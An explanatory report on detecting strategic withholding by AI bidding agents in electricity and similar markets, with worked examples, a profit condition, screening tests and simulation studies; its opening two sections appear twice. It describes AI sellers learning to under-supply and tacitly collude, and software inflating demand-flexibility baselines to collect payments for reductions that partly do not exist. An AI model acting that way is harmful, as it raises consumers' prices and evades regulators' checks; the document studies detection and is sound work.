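# Detecting strategic under-supply by AI agents in shared marketplaces

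## What strategic under-supply is and when it pays

Strategic under-supply, which economists usually call withholding, means holding back capacity that would be profitable to sell at the going price, in order to change that price. The seller gives up some sales and earns more on the rest. It can happen in any shared marketplace, where many sellers submit offers to one clearing or matching system, such as a power exchange, a market for computing capacity or a ride-hailing platform. Most of the field evidence comes from electricity, partly because power markets record offers and capacity in detail and partly because they are unusually vulnerable. Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, attribute this vulnerability to the difficulty of storing power in bulk, demand that hardly reacts to price, and bottlenecks in the grid.

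Software now decides many of the offers in such markets. An AI seller is a software agent (a trained bidding policy, an optimiser or a language model) that decides a seller's offers without anyone approving each one. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, describes this for large batteries in Australia's national electricity market. The owner sets general goals, such as an appetite for risk, and a program calculates and submits the offers. Eschenbaum thinks owners probably rarely override it. A unit can be missing from the market for several reasons, and only some of them involve the price, so checking whether such a program is withholding has to begin with the seller's profit.

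### How one price comes about

An offer is a quantity and the lowest price at which the seller will supply it. In a uniform-price market, the operator sorts all offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them in that order until demand is covered. The last accepted offer sets the price that every accepted seller receives, including those who asked for much less. Power engineers call the sorted list the merit order.

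Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, write the operator's task as a small cost-minimisation problem. With $c_i$ the asking price of offer $i$, $x_i$ the quantity accepted from it and $\bar{x}_i$ the quantity on offer, the cheapest way to serve a demand of $d$ costs

$$C^*(d) = \min_x \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \ge d, \quad 0 \le x_i \le \bar{x}_i .$$

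The market price is the cost of serving one more unit, which is the derivative of $C^*$. As demand increases, the price rises in steps, staying flat while the current offer has units left and then jumping to the price of the next offer.

A seller too small to affect the price does best by asking exactly its cost. A higher ask risks losing a profitable sale, a lower one risks a sale at a loss, and neither changes what the seller receives for its other units. This price-taking seller is the reference case for detection, so a competitive benchmark is an estimate of what the suspected seller would have offered had it taken the market price as given.

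### Two forms of withholding, and honest absence

In physical withholding, the seller does not offer available capacity at any price, or declares it unavailable. In economic withholding, the seller offers the capacity, but at a price so far above its cost that nobody buys it. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, uses both terms in its guidance on REMIT, the EU regulation against manipulation of wholesale energy markets. For either form, ACER considers whether the seller could influence the price in the circumstances of the case, and whether it had a legitimate technical, regulatory or economic reason for not offering the capacity or for offering it above marginal cost. A high price is not an offence in itself. When capacity is scarce, the price rises well above most sellers' costs, and ACER treats the resulting profits as legitimate income that can help cover fixed costs.

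The technical and regulatory reasons include a fault, maintenance, a line that cannot carry the power, and capacity that the seller must hold in reserve. A seller can easily give one of these reasons, and it can be hard to check. It is much easier to identify a gap between a unit's rated and offered capacity than to establish the reason for it, though *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* calls physical withholding straightforward to identify from rated capacity. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some German generators have reported outages for strategic reasons. They exclude all reported outages from their own analysis because nobody knows how many are false.

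## What strategic under-supply is and when it pays

Strategic under-supply, which economists usually call withholding, means keeping back capacity that would be profitable to sell at the going price, in order to raise that price. The seller gives up some sales but earns more on the rest. It can happen in any shared marketplace, where many sellers submit offers to one clearing or matching system, such as a power exchange, a market for computing capacity or a ride-hailing platform. Most of the field evidence comes from electricity, partly because power markets record offers and capacity in detail and partly because they are unusually vulnerable to withholding. In *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025) attribute this vulnerability to the difficulty of storing power in bulk, demand that hardly reacts to price, and bottlenecks in the grid.

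Software now decides many of the offers in such markets. An AI seller is a software agent (a trained bidding policy, an optimiser or a language model) that decides a seller's offers without anyone approving each one. According to Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, owners of large batteries in Australia's national electricity market set general goals, such as how much risk to take, and a program calculates and submits the offers. Eschenbaum thinks owners probably rarely override it. To tell whether such a program is withholding, one has to start with the seller's profit, because a unit can be missing from the market for reasons other than raising the price.

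### How one price comes about

An offer is a quantity and the lowest price at which the seller will supply it. In a uniform-price market, the operator ranks all offers from lowest to highest price and accepts them in that order until they cover demand. Power engineers call this ranking the merit order. The last accepted offer sets the price that every accepted seller receives, including those who asked for less.

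Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, write the operator's task as a small cost-minimisation problem. With $c_i$ the asking price of offer $i$, $x_i$ the quantity the operator accepts from it and $\bar{x}_i$ the quantity on offer, the cheapest way to serve a demand of $d$ costs

$$C^*(d) = \min_x \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \ge d, \quad 0 \le x_i \le \bar{x}_i .$$

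The market price is the derivative of $C^*$ with respect to demand, or the cost of serving one more unit. As demand rises, the price stays flat while the current offer still has units left, then jumps to the price of the next offer.

A seller too small to affect the market price, called a price-taker, does best by asking for exactly its cost. Asking for more risks losing a profitable sale, and asking for less risks selling at a loss. Neither changes what the seller receives for its other units. Detection compares a suspected seller's offers with a competitive benchmark, which estimates what that seller would have offered as a price-taker.

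### Two forms of withholding, and honest absence

Physical withholding means not offering available capacity at any price, or declaring it unavailable. Economic withholding means offering the capacity at a price so far above its cost that nobody buys it. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, uses both terms in its guidance on REMIT, the EU regulation against manipulation of wholesale energy markets. For either form, it asks whether the seller could influence the price in the circumstances of the case, and whether the seller had a legitimate technical, regulatory or economic reason for not offering the capacity or for offering it above marginal cost. A high price is not an offence in itself. When capacity is scarce, the price rises well above most sellers' costs, and ACER treats the resulting profits as legitimate income that can go towards fixed costs.

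The technical and regulatory reasons are faults, maintenance, lines that cannot carry the power, and capacity that the seller must hold in reserve. These reasons can be hard to check. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* (2024) calls physical withholding straightforward to identify from a unit's rated capacity, but that applies much more to the gap between rated and offered capacity than to the explanation for it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some German generators have reported outages for strategic reasons, and they exclude all reported outages from their own analysis because the extent of false reporting is unclear.

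The economic reason is opportunity cost, which is what a seller gives up by selling a unit now instead of later or in another market. Suppose a battery has one hour of charge left at five in the afternoon, when the price is 60, and its operator expects a price of 90 at seven. If the operator offers the charge at 90, it goes unsold at five, but the offer is honest because a price-taking operator would have made the same one. A gas plant's cost follows from a fuel price that anyone can look up, whereas the cost of emptying a battery depends on a forecast of later prices. Brock and colleagues point out that system operators therefore lack a clear, falsifiable way to recognise withholding by storage.

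The term "withholding" can mislead because its definition varies. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds* uses "economic withholding" for any offer above marginal cost that leaves capacity unsold, and it cites an earlier judgement that such offers by energy-limited units are "necessary to the efficient and reliable operation of the electric grid". ACER includes opportunity cost in marginal cost, so the battery's offer at 90 is not withholding under its definition.

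### A worked example

Four sellers serve buyers who will take a total of 100 units at any price. Seller A owns two blocks of capacity with different costs.

| Seller | Units available | Cost per unit | Units sold with honest offers | Units sold when A keeps back 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheap block | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| A, dearer block | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
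| D | 20 | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| Market price | | | 40 | 70 |

With honest offers, C supplies the last ten units and sets the price at 40. A sells all 60 of its units for 2,400, has costs of 1,200 and makes a profit of 1,200. Buyers pay 4,000 in total.

Now A withholds 15 of its more expensive units. C's 20 units no longer meet the remaining demand, so D supplies the last five and the price rises to 70. A sells 45 units for 3,150 at a cost of 750 and earns 2,400, twice as much as before. Buyers pay 7,000 for the same 100 units. Of their extra 3,000, A gets 1,200, B 900 and C 600. The remaining 300 is waste, because C and D produce 15 units at 40 and 70 that A could have produced at 30. B and C gain without changing their offers, so a high profit during a shortage is poor evidence of who caused it.

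When A withholds the first ten units, C replaces them from its spare capacity, so the price stays at 40 and A loses a margin of 10 on each. Withholding an eleventh unit brings D in and raises the price by 30. A earns more by stopping there, with a profit of 2,560, than by withholding 15. A well-informed seller withholds just enough to reach the next price step, which can be a small share of the market.

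Suppose A instead offers the 15 units at 100. The operator ranks them behind D's offer, still takes five units from D, and the price is again 70. Sales, payments and profits are the same as under physical withholding, but A can now show that it offered its full capacity. Pricing also gives A finer control than withholding the units does. If A asks 69 for the 15 units, it undercuts D, sells five of them, sets the price itself and earns 2,550.

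A is a pivotal seller, meaning that the market cannot meet demand without its capacity. But A did not need to be pivotal for under-supply to pay, because the jump from C's offer to D's was large enough.

### What forward contracts do to the incentive

A forward contract is a sale made in advance at a fixed price, and large power producers rely heavily on such contracts. According to Xu and colleagues, companies have commonly hedged almost all their output by the time the day-ahead market opens. Output sold forward earns the contract price, however high the market price goes.

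If A has sold 50 units forward, its contract revenue is the same whether or not it withholds, so the comparison can leave that revenue out. With honest offers, A produces 60 units at a cost of 1,200, delivers 50 under the contract and sells the other ten at 40, for a net of −800 before contract revenue. If A withholds 15 units, it produces 45 at a cost of 750 and must buy five more at 70 to meet the contract, for a net of −1,100, which is 300 worse. With no forward sales, withholding would gain A 1,200. Each unit sold forward reduces that gain by 30, so withholding breaks even when A has sold 40 units forward.

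Once a generator has sold enough forward, it gains by lowering the price. Suppose C has sold 40 units forward, twice its capacity. With honest offers, it produces ten units at a cost of 40 each and buys the other 30 at the market price of 40, spending 1,600 in total. If it instead offers its 20 units at 25, below their cost, the operator accepts all of them, A's more expensive block sets the price at 30, and C's total spending falls to 1,400. Xu and colleagues call this pushing in capacity and treat it as the opposite of withholding. They credit the economist Frank Wolak, who in 2000 studied how hedging affects bids, with finding that a sufficiently hedged generator should try to push the price below its own marginal cost.

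A hedged seller's interest in the price can still change from hour to hour, because the usual contracts cover a constant quantity over a month or a year while output varies hourly. A company can be fully hedged on average and still have unsold output in one hour, when it gains from a higher price, and a shortfall in the next, when it gains from a lower one. There is some field evidence that contracts restrain sellers, though it comes from a single company. Xu and colleagues report that in Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn's 2002 study of the California power crisis, the one supplier without significant signs of withholding had apparently sold most of its output forward. Contract positions are rarely public, so an outside observer often cannot tell which way a given seller wants the price to move.

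### The profit condition

The example generalises. Withholding one more unit pays when the price rise per unit withheld, times the quantity exposed to the market price, exceeds the margin lost on that unit. Let $q$ be the seller's output, $F$ the quantity it has sold forward at the price $p_F$, $p$ the market price, $c$ the cost of the unit in question (opportunity cost included) and $\delta$ the rise in price for each unit withheld. Treating cost as constant for simplicity, the seller's profit is

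$$\pi = q\,(p - c) + F\,(p_F - p).$$

Taking one unit away raises $p$ by $\delta$, which is worth $\delta$ on every unit of $q$ and costs $\delta$ on every unit of $F$. It also forfeits $p - c$ on the missing unit. So withholding pays when

$$\delta\,(q - F) > p - c .$$

Xu and colleagues derive the same expression and estimate it hour by hour for German plants. They find withholding profitable in 18% of the unit-hours they study.

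Real offers come in steps, so $\delta$ is zero over some ranges and very large at others, and a seller has to test withholding whole blocks. If A withholds its block of 15 units, the price rises by 30, or 2 per unit withheld, and A still sells 45 units. With nothing sold forward, the left side is 2 × 45 = 90, which exceeds the lost margin of 10. With 40 units sold forward, both sides equal 10, and with 50 the left side is negative.

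A withholds its more expensive block because that block earns a smaller margin. At the old price, withholding a unit that costs 30 forfeits only 10 in profit, while withholding one that costs 10 forfeits 30. Barely profitable capacity is therefore the least costly to withhold. This makes detection harder, because for such capacity a small error in the cost estimate is enough to make an honest decision not to offer it look strategic.

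The price term $\delta$ depends on how readily other generators and consumers adjust when one company changes its output. *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market* (2026) measures this by the slope of the residual demand curve. If rivals have plenty of spare capacity at nearly the same cost, $\delta$ is close to zero and withholding only loses sales. If a congested line keeps rivals out, $\delta$ is large, even for a seller with a modest share of the whole market.

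Batteries show how much this can vary. In Britain's balancing market, where the system operator buys late adjustments to supply and demand, *Decarbonising price formation* (2026) found that 137 batteries set the price at some point in 2025, with the top five accounting for 13.8% of the times a battery did so. It concludes that no individual battery could influence the price, whatever its operator intended. Eschenbaum reaches a different result for Australia, where rerunning the market with one battery's held-back capacity offered at the going price moved the regional price by 1.28 dollars per megawatt-hour in the median case and by more than 6 dollars in the top tenth. The two studies cover different markets and use different measures. How often a unit sets the price is an indirect guide to $\delta$, and the British study acknowledges that withholding would make a unit appear at the margin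 less often. It also counts each battery separately, although an owner of twenty batteries has the output of all twenty exposed to the price.

### When the seller is an AI agent

The same economics applies to human traders, who worked out this inequality from their company's costs and contracts long before anyone automated the job. Automation first changes how often a seller can do the calculation. A five-minute market clears 288 times a day, and an AI seller can recompute the condition for each clearing, using the latest forecast of rivals' offers, its current forward position and a fresh estimate of what stored energy is worth. It can withhold for one interval in which $\delta$ is large and offer everything in the next.

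The other change concerns instructions. A seller's program can arrive at withholding from a profit objective alone, and Brock and colleagues give a clear view of how. Their simulated battery operators submit only quantities, and training adjusts each operator's policy in whatever direction raises its own revenue. An operator that sells $q$ units takes in $pq$, so one more unit changes its revenue by

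$$p - \delta q .$$

The second term is the price effect from the profit condition, with $F$ set to zero because the model omits forward contracts. It enters each training step through revenue, so nobody has to code it explicitly. The value of saving energy for later enters the same way, through future revenue. The price effect grows with the operator's share of the fleet, and the results are consistent with this. As 48 identical batteries went from many owners to one, total storage revenue rose and the system's fuel savings shrank. The single owner charged and discharged more slowly, which preserved the gaps between high and low prices. A hedged operator would have a weaker incentive to under-supply than the simulated one.

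The operators in that model could withhold only by quantity. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulate withholding by price. Their four generators always offer full capacity, and each learns only how steeply its asking prices should climb above its true cost. With profit as their only objective, the generators learned to ask for more than cost. Asking prices did not systematically fall when Seredyński and Tsaousoglou removed nearly all of the agents' memory and concern for future profit. They offer a plausible but unproven explanation that grid limits made high asks profitable within a single clearing. Some of their scenarios also showed signs of tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices up by reacting to each other without an agreement, but a single seller can meet the profit condition in one round.

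This makes the definition harder to apply, because withholding means keeping capacity back "in order to" change the price, and a policy trained on revenue may contain no statement of purpose for an investigator to find. ACER avoids this problem by looking at effects. It reads REMIT as requiring intent for attempted manipulation but not for manipulation itself, and as holding whoever uses a trading algorithm responsible for its behaviour even when the cause is poor design. The workable test for detection is whether a price-taker, a seller that cannot move the price, would have made the same offer given the same costs, contracts and forecasts.

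## What AI sellers have been found to do

In a simulation, researchers can apply that test exactly, because they know every cost and can clear the same market again with sellers that ignore their own effect on the price. Most of the evidence on AI sellers that choose quantities comes from simulated markets, where the sellers are trained battery policies or language models. There is much less evidence from live markets, and a good part of it concerns behaviour that only resembles under-supply.

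### How a battery withholds

A battery owner earns money by buying energy when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Buying raises the low price and selling lowers the high one, so each unit traded narrows the gap the owner profits from. A small owner can ignore this effect, but an owner with a large share of the batteries earns less on all its other units each time it trades one more, so it makes more money by trading less.

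Suppose the price is $20 + X$ in the cheap hour and $60 - X$ in the dear hour, where $X$ is the number of units that all batteries together move from one hour to the other, without losses. The gap between the two prices is then $40 - 2X$. With $n$ equal owners, an owner that moves $x$ units earns $x(40 - 2X)$, and it gains from moving more until

$$40 - 2X - 2x = 0, \quad \text{which gives} \quad X = \frac{20n}{n+1}.$$

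The efficient amount is 20 units, which closes the gap completely.

| Owners | Units moved | Remaining price gap | Revenue of all owners | Fuel cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 19.6 | 0.8 | 16 | 400 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 178 | 356 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 300 |

The last column assumes prices equal the generators' marginal costs. A single owner moves half the efficient amount, earns more than any larger group of owners would, and leaves a quarter of the possible savings unrealised.

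In this kind of withholding, the single owner never buys the missing ten units in the cheap hour. In the expensive hour it may well sell every unit it has stored, so an investigator who compares its offers with its stored energy at that moment finds nothing missing. To see the shortfall, the investigator has to look at both hours and work out how much energy a price-taking owner would have stored.

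### The storage-fleet game

In a much more detailed simulated market, Brock and colleagues found that a battery fleet earned more and saved less fuel as its ownership became more concentrated. They used a public test grid with a year of five-minute data on demand and renewable output, thinned to hourly steps. The original grid has one battery, which can deliver 50 megawatts for three hours. They put in 48 copies, totaling 2.4 gigawatts, about the size of typical swings in demand. They divided the fleet equally in each of the ten possible ways, from 48 owners with 2.1% each to one owner with all of it. The batteries are the same in every case, so any difference in the outcome comes from ownership.

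Each battery's policy is a fairly simple formula with 128 adjustable weights that determines how much to buy or sell. Its inputs are the time of year, week and day, the current deviation of demand from its usual pattern, and the battery's own charge. Brock and colleagues first trained the policies to minimise the fuel cost of the whole system, which is roughly what perfect competition would achieve. They then trained them for another 500 rounds to maximise each owner's revenue instead. Every policy therefore started from efficient behaviour and moved away from it only as far as its owner's share of the fleet made that profitable.

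With many small owners, revenue and fuel savings both stayed close to the efficient case. Brock and colleagues plot the effect of concentration as curves without stating percentages, so their results give the direction of the effect but not its size. In a sample week, the efficient fleet worked aggressively enough to flatten demand, while the single owner's slower fleet kept a similar daily rhythm. An observer would therefore see the single owner's batteries follow the normal pattern of charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, but do less of both.

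Much of the money in this market comes from a jump in the test grid's price. The price is zero when renewable output exceeds demand, jumps to around 20 dollars per megawatt-hour once demand exceeds renewable output, and then climbs gradually to about 35. Charging adds to demand, so a fleet that charges too much in a surplus hour can trigger the jump and end up paying for energy that would have been free. A large owner therefore has good reason to stop charging before that point.

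Brock and colleagues wanted to compute equilibria, so their study is not a forecast of what a deployed program will learn. Their training procedure differentiated directly through the market model, which gave each update exact information about how the price would respond. A real battery program has to estimate that response from noisy data. All the owners in a run also started alike and received the same updates, so their policies stayed identical, and the study cannot show what happens when one owner withholds among competitive rivals. Although the source data came in five-minute intervals, the simulated market moves in hourly steps, so the study has no bearing on offers that change within minutes.

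The model also leaves out forward contracts, which would weaken the incentive to withhold, and congested lines, which could strengthen it. Brock and colleagues also checked whether any owner could gain by adjusting its policy slightly. It appeared that none could when shares were large, but the check was inconclusive when shares were small. The study's clearest evidence comes from the case of a single owner, which has no rivals in storage to coordinate with and so withholds only because of its own effect on the price.

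### Language models that choose quantities

The Cournot model describes markets in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Economists usually compare outcomes in these markets with the Nash equilibrium, in which no firm can raise its profit by changing only its own decision. Researchers have used language models as the firms in such markets for some time. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that their agents, which sold several products, divided the products among themselves. This affects buyers of any one product much as under-supply does, but it requires more than one seller.

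*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models run firms. Each period, a firm decides how much to produce and how much to invest. Investment lowers the firm's production cost for that period only, and a firm can invest at most 20% of its starting profit. The models are given their own past decisions, total output, and the resulting prices and profits, but not the formula that turns output into a price, which they have to infer.

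Deshpande and Jacobson set the language models against two kinds of mechanical player. One always chooses its Nash equilibrium output and investment. The other, a best-response player, picks whatever would have been most profitable given the latest market feedback. The language models made close to optimal decisions against both, and GPT-4 did especially well. When language models played each other, their combined output was below the Nash level and the price stayed above the Nash price.

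In markets with several firms of different sizes, medium and large firms run by language models produced less than their Nash quantities, while small ones produced about their Nash quantities or more. A small firm sells few units, so it loses little when extra output lowers the price. When its larger rivals hold back, it can profit by selling more, as seller C did in the worked example.

Deshpande and Jacobson give two different figures for how far the price rose. In their abstract, they put the highest prices at up to 200% above the Nash level, or three times that level. In their introduction, they put them at up to 200% of the Nash level, or twice that level. The lower figure is safer to use. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so neither figure is a good guide to what current models would do.

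#### Below Nash and below competitive

The Nash level is a different benchmark from the price-taking seller that defines withholding. A firm at the Nash equilibrium already takes its own effect on the price into account, so it already produces less than a price-taker would. The equations in Deshpande and Jacobson's model make this easy to see. The price depends on total output $Q$ through

$$p = A\,Q^{\epsilon},$$

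where $A$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is a negative number that measures how strongly the price reacts. They set the starting price to 1 and choose each firm's cost so that the starting point is a Nash equilibrium. For a firm with market share $s_i$, this gives a unit cost of

$$w_i = 1 + \epsilon s_i .$$

The margin is therefore $-\epsilon s_i$, which grows with the firm's share. This is the profit condition from the previous section at its break-even point.

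With two equal firms and $\epsilon$ set to −2/3 for round numbers, each firm has a unit cost of 0.67. If their total output at the Nash equilibrium is 100, then, ignoring investment, they would produce 184 as price-takers and drive the price down to 0.67. If they maximised their joint profit, they would produce 35, at a price of 2. Deshpande and Jacobson's benchmark treats an output of 100 as normal, although it is a little over half of what price-takers would supply.

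The near-optimal play against mechanical rivals is therefore also evidence of withholding. A language model that responds well to a Nash player has learned, from feedback alone, to hold back output as far as its own profit justifies. When language models compete with each other, they reduce output further, to below the Nash level.

Deshpande and Jacobson tested a remedy: they forced the few largest firms to play best responses and let the language models run the rest. The price returned to the Nash level. A regulator who copied this would remove only the reduction in supply beyond the Nash level, so the price would stay above the competitive one. In the two-firm example, it would fall from 2 to 1, while competitive sellers would charge 0.67.

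#### Whether the models coordinated

Deshpande and Jacobson call the result tacit collusion and rule out plain error for several reasons. The same models played well against the mechanical rivals. Their investment decisions, which affect only their own costs, stayed close to the optimum, while their production decisions, which move the shared price, did not. Small firms did not cut output, so the models were not simply producing little out of habit.

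These reasons make incompetence an unlikely explanation, but they do not quite establish collusion. In the usual economic account, sellers sustain high prices because each expects the others to punish it for selling more. Skill against a mechanical rival does not show that two language models expect this of each other, since they could also have drifted to low output together and found no reason to change. Deshpande and Jacobson note that economists look for reward and punishment as the mark of collusion, and that critics of simulated experiments see little evidence of systematic collusion. Only the cause of the reduced output is in dispute, so the reduction itself is still a finding for someone who has to detect under-supply.

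### Inflated baselines in British flexibility services

*AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2026), a British government review, has drawn attention to AI programs that manipulate electricity markets. Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, examined how AI could safely support a more flexible and reliable power system. One of the report's four groups of recommendations concerns governance for systems that act with growing autonomy. The government published the report on 8 September 2026, and Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) gives its title as *The Grid We Need Now*.

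The manipulation concerns the Demand Flexibility Service, which pays households to use less electricity when the grid is short of supply. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the method in *英国拉响警报* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's coverage of the report. The payment depends on how far a household's consumption falls below its historical baseline. If the grid operator usually calls for reductions at seven in the evening, a program can run a heat pump or charge a home battery at that hour on earlier days. This raises the baseline and makes the later reduction look larger than it is.

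If a household normally uses 2 kilowatt-hours in that hour and cuts its use to 1.5 when the operator asks, it saves 0.5. But if its software raised consumption to 3 on the earlier days, the measured saving is 1.5, and the payment triples for the same reduction. The extra electricity costs money, so this is profitable only if the household can use the energy later or the payments are large enough.

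Unlike an under-supplying seller, which holds back real capacity, the household makes money by selling a reduction that partly does not exist. The household also doesn't need to influence the market price, so even the smallest participant can do this. Detection is difficult because the operator measures the program's behaviour against a baseline that the program has shaped. An investigator who estimates a seller's normal offers from its past offers would have the same problem, because a program that has always withheld would look normal.

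According to 凤凰网, Yu also warns of tacit collusion between independent programs and wants Britain's competition and energy regulators, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and Ofgem, to develop the ability to monitor algorithms before such behaviour takes hold. 凤凰网 describes a mechanism but gives no measured case of either problem. The research behind the review also consisted largely of expert opinion. The *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), an update published three months earlier, listed over 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews with experts. These are a reasonable basis for identifying a risk, but they cannot show how often anyone exploits it.

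The UK government has not yet taken a position. On the day it published the review, it opened a call for evidence, *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), which runs until 6 November 2026. One of its questions is whether current market and regulatory arrangements will still work when AI systems coordinate activity at greater speed and scale. The government plans to respond to Yu's recommendations in a later strategy.

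### Evidence from live markets

Neither these British documents nor the wider official discussions of algorithms and competition contain a field case showing that an AI seller withheld supply. The CMA's blog post *AI and collusion* (2026) lists theory, experiments and simulations, but only "a few real-world, empirical studies" of algorithmic collusion. It names two, one by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations and one by Musolff on online retail. Both are about sellers that set prices, so neither provides much evidence about withheld capacity.

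The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the country's electricity market, has studied the risk but does not report a case either. Its internal staff research, *AI and energy*, recommended that operators publish only the minimum information needed for efficient bidding, and nothing that would help a rival predict a generator's pricing or reveal how much energy a competitor can store. It also proposed a working group with the competition and energy regulators. According to RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*, the Commission released the research more than a year after completing it. The Commission attributed the growing risk to better information about competitors and the development of AI tools, and thought the spread of home batteries could offset part of it.

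Britain has a well-documented case of storage operators responding to a flawed incentive, though it involves too much supply in the wrong place. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-Trading Policy Paper* (2026) describes a battery or other storage plant behind a congested power line. The plant sells its energy in the national wholesale market, where the price doesn't reflect the congestion. The national system operator, NESO, then has to reduce the plant's output to protect the line. The plant still has the energy, so it can sell it again and NESO has to intervene again, until the congestion clears.

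NESO's *Dispatch efficiency beyond energy* puts the additional cost in 2025 at between £58.2 million and £97.9 million, and reports that the cost grew by 50% from one financial year to the next. NESO calls the cycle a rational response to the incentives and "not malicious behaviour". According to Traders Union's *Britain power market flaw adds £99mn to consumer bills*, Ofgem says the practice breaks no market rules but has reminded operators to keep their trading algorithms within them. The incentive is the same for a human trader and for a program, so an investigator cannot tell from the pattern alone which of them chose it.

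The closest field evidence on withholding comes from batteries. Brock and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of past storage bids in California, which concluded that operators there may already be influencing prices. Eschenbaum's Australian results go further because they cover batteries whose offers are calculated by a program, and they measure how far the held-back capacity would have moved the price. However, a price effect does not show whether a battery with no influence on prices would also have saved its charge. Public records of offers do not include the forecast that could settle this question.

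## Screening for sellers who can move the price and for unusual offers

An investigator who cannot see a seller's forecasts can still use records of capacity and offers to work out which sellers could move the price and whose offers changed. Economists do this with screens, which are statistics that pick out sellers or periods for closer study but are not proof by themselves. Structural screens need only data on capacity, cost, demand and ownership, so a market operator can compute them before anyone submits an offer, whereas behavioural screens need the offers.

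### Pivotal sellers and the residual supply index

To run the pivotal-seller test, an operator removes one seller's capacity and checks whether everyone else's can still meet demand. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, objects that a yes or no is too crude, because a seller slightly short of being pivotal can also raise the price. She worked at CAISO, California's grid operator, soon after the state's power crisis of 2000–2001. She recommends the residual supply index, which keeps the ratio behind the yes or no:

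$$R_i = \frac{S - (K_i - F_i)}{D}.$$

Here $S$ is total supply, $K_i$ the seller's capacity, $F_i$ the part it has already sold under fixed-price contracts, and $D$ demand, including the reserves the operator must buy. A seller with an index below 1 is pivotal.

The four-seller example has 130 units of capacity and a demand of 100. With no forward contracts, the index comes out as follows.

| Seller | Capacity | Share of capacity | Index | Index counting only capacity that costs up to 60 | Gain from withholding 11 units |
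|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 46% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1,360 |
| B | 30 | 23% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 350 |
| C | 20 | 15% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 270 |
| D | 20 | 15% | 1.10 | none counted | 0 |

Only A is pivotal. B's index is exactly 1.00, so the other three have just enough capacity to meet demand without it, but B would still profit from withholding. If B withholds 11 units, D has to supply one, the price rises from 40 to 70, and B earns 950 on 19 units instead of 600 on 30. C can also profit by withholding, even though its index is 1.10. D has the same index as C but no influence on the price, because it sells nothing when all sellers make honest offers.

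The index is misleading here because it counts D's 20 units in full, although they cost 70 and do nothing to hold the price at 40. CAISO's market surveillance committee raised this problem in its review of pivotal-seller tests (CAISO, 2013). It noted that generators can sometimes raise prices without being fully pivotal. It also said the tests can overstate competition because CAISO did not check whether the spare supply was cheap enough to matter, and because its process could not account for the cost of starting up idle plants. Excluding capacity that costs more than 60, one and a half times the honest price, fixes the problem in the example. A, B and C, the three sellers who gain from withholding, are then all pivotal.

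Selling forward raises a seller's index, as it should. If A has sold 40 units forward, only 20 of its units count against it and its index rises to 1.10. Withholding 15 units also stops being profitable for A at that level of contracts. The match is a coincidence of the numbers, but the reason for subtracting contracts is the same as in the profit condition. An outsider who doesn't know the contracts has to leave $F_i$ out and will overstate the market power of hedged sellers.

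Sheffrin suggested, "for discussion purpose only", that the index should exceed 1.10 in at least 95% of the hours of a year. She set the threshold above 1 to allow for possible collusion, and allowed some exceptions so that prices could still rise in a real shortage. Five Californian suppliers would have failed in 2000, with an index below 1.10 in 19.5% to 23.3% of hours. When she added 5,050 megawatts of capacity to the calculation, two of them passed and three narrowly failed, which shows that a seller's result can change when others build power stations.

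### The three-pivotal-supplier test

PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, uses a stricter test that removes three sellers at a time. The rules are in the tariff text attached to PJM's *Compliance Filing to Provide Prior Notice of May 26, 2026 Effective Date* (2026). PJM applies the test to individual transmission limits, not the whole market. When a line reaches its limit, PJM adds up the extra output that could relieve it, adjusted for how strongly each plant's output affects that line. It leaves out plants whose effect is below a cutoff, normally 3%, and supply that would cost more than 150% of the clearing price calculated from sellers' costs.

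PJM then tests each supplier by leaving out its supply and that of the two largest other suppliers. If the remaining supply cannot relieve the line, the supplier fails the test, and PJM may replace its offers with cost-based ones.

Every seller in the example fails when the same calculation covers the whole market. Removing any seller along with the two largest others leaves 20 units for a demand of 100, an index of 0.20. With the 150% cutoff, D's capacity does not count, so the other three sellers hold all the capacity that is counted. A market needs many sellers to pass. If capacity exceeds demand by 30% and all sellers are the same size, the market needs five sellers for none to be pivotal alone and thirteen for no three to be pivotal together.

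CAISO's committee thought that market power would be very difficult to exercise if enough competitively priced supply remained after the three largest suppliers withdrew, and that the same might hold if only the two largest withdrew. But the tests also counted supply that was too expensive to restrain anyone, so the committee did not conclude that the three-supplier test was too cautious in practice.

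Failing the test is common and usually innocent. The *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, rated the structure of local markets "Not Competitive" and the behaviour of participants "Competitive". The test therefore identifies sellers who could profit from withholding, most of whom may be offering at cost. Chatterjee (2024), of the US energy regulator FERC, explains that some US operators instead start with the offer, checking whether it is far above a reference level and whether it moved the price.

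### Why market share is a poor guide

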